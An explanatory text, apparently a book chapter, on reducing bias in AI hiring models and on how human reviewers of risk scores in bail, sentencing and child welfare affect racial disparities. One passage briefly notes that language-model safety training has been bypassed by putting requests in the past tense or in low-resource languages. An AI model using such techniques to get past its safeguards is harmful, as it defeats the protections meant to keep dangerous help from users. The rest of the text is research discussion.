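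In the realistic hiring tests, the edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. The researchers also tested a proxy for race by taking résumés without names and adding membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap, even though the researchers had found the directions using separate texts unrelated to colleges.

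The cost varied by model. On a general knowledge test, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

This is good evidence that an internal edit can be more robust than an instruction, but it covers only two contrasts, Black versus white and male versus female, and the prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model normally don't have. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), using a different method on two smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and did not generalize well to new prompts.

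The edit is also open to an objection of principle, because it is a more thorough version of deleting the protected attribute. It suits a test with identical résumés, where race shouldn't matter. But a model that can't represent race also can't correct for referees who write weaker letters about Black applicants. It is also unknown whether the edit would help speakers of a stigmatised dialect, since the model may link "lazy" with features of the dialect that lie in a different direction from the one edited.

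### Correcting the model earlier

Biderman and colleagues think correcting models after training is backwards. They borrow the phrase "fix it in post" from film-making, where crews leave problems from shooting for the editors to fix. In their view, AI developers should ask why a model developed a fault during training instead of repeatedly patching the finished model. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's biases from its training data, then intervene during training when a bias starts to appear, and eventually design training that doesn't produce it.

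Much of the evidence that later corrections are fragile comes from safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. People have bypassed this training by putting requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further training on harmless material can weaken it. The dialect and hiring studies show that fairness corrections are similarly fragile. Karvonen and Marks's edit to a finished model is a counterexample, at least for race and sex in hiring, because the correction held up in new settings.

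The bigger difficulty, which *Position* acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to do what it recommends. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image model's pictures of each profession to match the real share. Training on pictures with the right share isn't enough, because models can exaggerate the patterns in their data. Biderman and colleagues cite work on classifiers which found that this exaggeration happens mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the category the model is meant to learn. Nobody yet has a formula for the share of women in the training data that would give the desired result.

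Intervening earlier can also fail. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the common assumption that stereotypes in a general language model pass into the tools that people build from it. They reduced the stereotypes in a model before *fine-tuning* it (training it further on examples of one task), then measured how the finished classifiers treated different groups. One classifier guessed people's occupations from their online biographies, and the other detected toxic comments.

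Reducing bias in the general model did little to make either classifier fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than bias in the general model did. But the first stage of training still mattered, because simply rebalancing how often groups appeared with particular labels in the fine-tuning data did not work on a model that had already learned from a large body of text.

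These were small models by current standards, and fine-tuning gave them a new set of labels to learn. Many employers now use a chatbot with only a prompt, so there is no later dataset to replace what the model first learned. Biderman and colleagues also cite newer evidence that bias from the main training can persist through fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how much the model learns about the groups from the later data. Ten thousand biased assessments of job applicants could easily outweigh unbiased earlier training, while a few hundred polite conversations may not change the associations about dialect that a model already has.

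*Position* is therefore more convincing as a research programme than as advice to someone who has to release a product next month, and it accepts that short-term corrections are often necessary. A company that fine-tunes a model should check its own examples first, since they're the part it controls. A company that only writes prompts should run matched pairs through the complete system, with the company description, the selection rule and the kind of language real applicants use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

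## Having people review the model's recommendations

Matched pairs can reveal that a system is unfair, but someone still has to deal with the unfair recommendations it makes. Most organisations leave this to a person, in one of three arrangements:

- *Advice before a decision*: a judge sees a risk score and then chooses the sentence.
- *Approval after a decision*: the model accepts or refuses a loan application, and a loan officer confirms or reverses the result.
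- *Review of flagged cases only*: the model handles most cases alone and sends a few to a person, such as those with scores close to the cutoff.

Real review procedures often mix approaches. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A caseworker gathers information, makes a recommendation, and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives the family a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score, then decides whether to investigate. The tool marks the riskiest cases as "mandatory" investigations, but a supervisor can still decline to investigate them by documenting a reason.

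Recruiters who review only the applicants a hiring model recommends can't catch its wrongful rejections. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Even if the recruiters never make a mistake, 90 qualified people from group A get through and only 70 from group B.

A reviewer who sees the case needs to know something that the model didn't take into account. It also helps to know what the model predicts and from which inputs. For example, a nurse who thinks the health-cost score measures illness has no reason to question a low score for a sick patient with small bills. Reviewers also need time to look, the authority to disagree, and the overall figures for each group, since a gap between groups doesn't show in single cases.

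People reviewing a model's recommendations can trust them too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it's wrong, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore good recommendations after seeing the model make mistakes.

### Experiments with defendants and job applicants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use a model's advice about defendants awaiting trial. They used US Justice Department records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, so they knew who had later missed a hearing or been arrested again (29.8% had). They trained a model on five features: age, type of offence, and numbers of past arrests, convictions and missed hearings. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

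They then recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person read profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a set of 500, and estimated each one's risk in steps of 10%. The profiles gave the model's five features plus the defendant's race and sex. People in a randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. Everyone earned a bonus based on this score:

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

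People who saw the model's estimates were still less accurate than the model. The task was hard for everyone. The average bonus was $1.54 out of a possible $2, which implies an average reward of 0.77 across both groups. Answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, if the 500 defendants got into trouble as often as those in the full data. More confident people tended to be less accurate, and people's opinions of the model's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it had been.

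To measure how much the advice changed people's estimates of a defendant's risk, Green and Chen calculated

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people without advice, t is the average from people with it, and r is the model's estimate. If c is 30%, r is 50% and t is 38%, the influence is 0.4, which means the advice moved the average estimate 40% of the way to the model's.

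When the model's advice was to raise the estimate, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants. For example, an influence of 0.40 for white defendants would be about 0.50 for Black defendants. People were also 36.4% more likely to go above the model's estimate when the defendant was Black. The model didn't use race, so these differences came from how people used its advice.

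In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the model's advice. Almost all of them made people more accurate than they were without a model. But none enabled people to judge when the model was reliable, and racial bias in how people used the advice remained in every version. Seeing the scores also made people more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on this research.

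The participants in these experiments were members of the public working online, and judges may behave differently. The experiments also used a fairly ordinary model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how people make hiring decisions when the model favours one race. As *BiasLab* (2026) reports, people working without AI chose candidates from every group at equal rates, but those given biased recommendations chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

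The 90% figure is the highest rate, not the average. The equal rates without AI suggest that the preference came from the model rather than the people. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, who added their own bias to the advice, Wilson and colleagues' participants adopted a bias they had not shown before.

### Judges who used risk scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied real sentences for serious crimes in Virginia, where officials gave judges risk scores to reduce the number of people sent to prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, according to a 2019 version of the paper. But the researchers could not detect a fall in either imprisonment or reoffending, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

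In another version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were also more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white. But their simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the scores, racial disparities might have grown slightly, and defendants under 23 would have gone to prison more often relative to older ones. Some judges may have been deliberately lenient towards young people, whom the scores treated as high risks. A count of overrides can't distinguish this leniency from favouritism towards white defendants.

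In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. The scores supported immediate release without a money payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35% before it started falling back. Green and Chen cite an analysis that found no effect on racial disparities, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a later one by Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap grew. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black.

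### Child welfare workers who corrected a model

De-Arteaga and colleagues' own study is more encouraging. After Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a software fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into some of the calculations, so staff saw some wrong scores. The researchers later compared these with the scores staff should have seen.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported this choice. The county then provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

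Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly displayed a case as mandatory, they still investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases displayed as mandatory. Most of the errors were also small, and staff could find them because they had the correct records. A model trained on biased labels produces unfair scores from correct records, so rereading the records would not reveal the fault.

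Cheng and colleagues studied race in the same county. The county later sent them better data, which they used for a corrected analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the corrected shares of children whose families staff investigated, and the shares they would have investigated if they had always followed the tool. It leaves out cases in which staff had no choice.

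| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

At a cutoff of 15, the tool's gap is 17.9 points, compared with 7.1 for staff. These figures aren't quite comparable, because that cutoff would mean investigating 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. But the tool's gap is larger than the staff's even in the bottom row, where it would investigate only 27%. The first two rows show that the staff's gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so staff may have continued to decide much as before.

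Interviews suggest how staff kept the racial gap down. They thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, the courts or the county. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, describes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant. Black families in the county often have longer histories of this kind, so giving those histories less weight narrowed the gap, though staff mostly didn't intend this. Staff also discussed uncertain cases with each other.

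A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer if Black children in the county really were in danger more often. The study can't settle this because it measures accuracy using later reports and foster placements, which the decision to investigate can affect. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff with the tool in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

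### A trial with outcomes from outside the agency

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem by using hospital records. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For 4,681 children, chance determined whether the team could see a score from a tool like Allegheny's. The teams did not have to use the score.

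Children whose teams could see the tool's score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, though that result alone could be due to chance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant. Teams with the tool did not investigate more families or favour those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, so the score may have saved them from having to piece together a family's history.

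Without the tool, the investigation rate was 60 percentage points higher for Black children with below-average risk scores than for other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Letting the tool decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They concluded that people with the tool probably did better than either people or the tool would have done alone. The estimate for the tool alone is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams with and without the tool, because it depends on assumptions about families whom nobody investigated.

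### Why review worked in some places

The clearest difference is in what people knew. Green and Chen's participants saw the model's five features plus race and sex, so their only extra information was two facts that should not have affected their answers. Child welfare staff knew what the caller had just reported, which neither tool used. A child with no history might get a low score even if the caller described serious abuse.

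Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because judges also know far more about a case than a risk score includes. A criminal sentence has several purposes, and a judge who disagrees with a score may be pursuing one that the model doesn't account for. In Colorado, teams had to agree on their decisions, and the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams. In Allegheny County, a second person checked each decision.

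Experience may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and might not have caught its errors otherwise. New staff who have always had a score could be less able to work without one. Earlier researchers also linked automation bias to time pressure and complicated tasks, and found less of it when people have to answer for their decisions. Nobody has varied all of these conditions one at a time in a real agency, so their relative importance is unknown.

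### When reviewed decisions become new labels

An organisation that retrains its model on reviewers' final decisions is using those reviewers as annotators who have already seen the model's answer. Their errors then carry over into the next model.

Suppose a fair model recommends 60% of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. Without advice, recruiters would accept 60% of group A but only 50% of group B. The model's advice moves them 80% of the way towards its own rate, so they accept 58% of group B. The next model learns to recommend 58%, the recruiters then accept 56.4%, and the gap keeps growing. If each new model reproduces the last round of decisions exactly,

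gap after n rounds = g + wⁿ(m − g)

Here, m is the first model's gap, g is the gap the recruiters would produce on their own, and w is the influence of the advice. In the example, m is 0, g is 10 points and w is 0.8. The gap is about 5 points after three rounds and 9 after ten.

Unless the recruiters follow the model completely, their own gap replaces the model's in the long run, which is an improvement if they are fair and the model isn't. If they do follow it completely (w = 1), the original gap never changes, even though a person has approved every decision. The formula assumes that advice has the same influence for both groups, which Green and Chen's results give reason to doubt.

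Recorded outcomes can have the same problem. Allegheny's tool learned partly from whether the county placed a child in foster care. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that only the county can remove a child, so an investigation itself makes removal more likely. A family investigated because of a high score may also score higher next time, since its record is longer. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, simulated repeated scoring with an urn model like the one used for police patrols and found that risk can spread from one decision to the next in ways that a single test would miss.

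To limit the model's influence on reviewers, the organisation can have them record their own view before they see the model's recommendation. These first views can still be biased, but the model has not influenced them. The organisation should store them separately from the recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override and the later outcome, because a developer who has only the final decisions can't tell whether a reviewer thought about a case or just accepted the recommendation.

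### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight of high-risk systems will become compulsory, from December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

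- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

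Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness and divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Yet the user organisation usually sets the reviewers' workload and deadlines. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers make decisions fairer. Reviewers could have a warning, a manual and an override button and still approve every unfair recommendation.

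### Testing a review step

To find out whether review helps, an organisation can compare decisions made by people alone, by the model alone, and by people with the model. The comparison needs cases whose true outcomes are known from a source that neither the model nor the reviewers influenced. In Colorado, that source was hospital records. An employer could use applications that independent experts have relabelled, including some that the model rejected.

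Suppose an employer tests all three arrangements on equal numbers of qualified applicants from two groups, and all three wrongly accept the same share of unqualified ones. These are the shares of qualified applicants accepted:

| | Group A | Group B | Overall | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 70% | 66% | 68% | 4 |
| Model alone | 82% | 70% | 76% | 12 |
| Recruiters with the model | 84% | 68% | 76% | 16 |

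Adding recruiters to the model helped group A and harmed group B, but an employer that looked only at the overall column would see no difference. Comparing recruiters with and without the model would also hide the harm, because both groups do better when recruiters use it. The harm to group B appears only in the comparison with the model alone.

Such a test needs many cases. If each arrangement were tested on a different set of 400 qualified applicants per group, the 4-point rise in the gap would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 4 points would take about 1,700 per group in each arrangement. Using the same applicants in all three arrangements can also reduce it, provided no recruiter sees the same application twice.

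The employer should test its own recruiters under their normal workload, since people with unlimited time may catch errors that busy ones miss. The test should use closed cases, so that no real applicant loses a job because of it. The employer can add wrong recommendations to some of these cases, half too harsh and half too lenient, in equal numbers for each group. If recruiters correct 60% of the harsh errors for group A and 30% for group B, review will widen the gap between the groups even when the model makes the same mistakes about both.

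If recruiters using the model do worse for some group than the model alone, the employer can change what recruiters see, have them record their own view before they see the model's recommendation, or give them more time, and then repeat the test.
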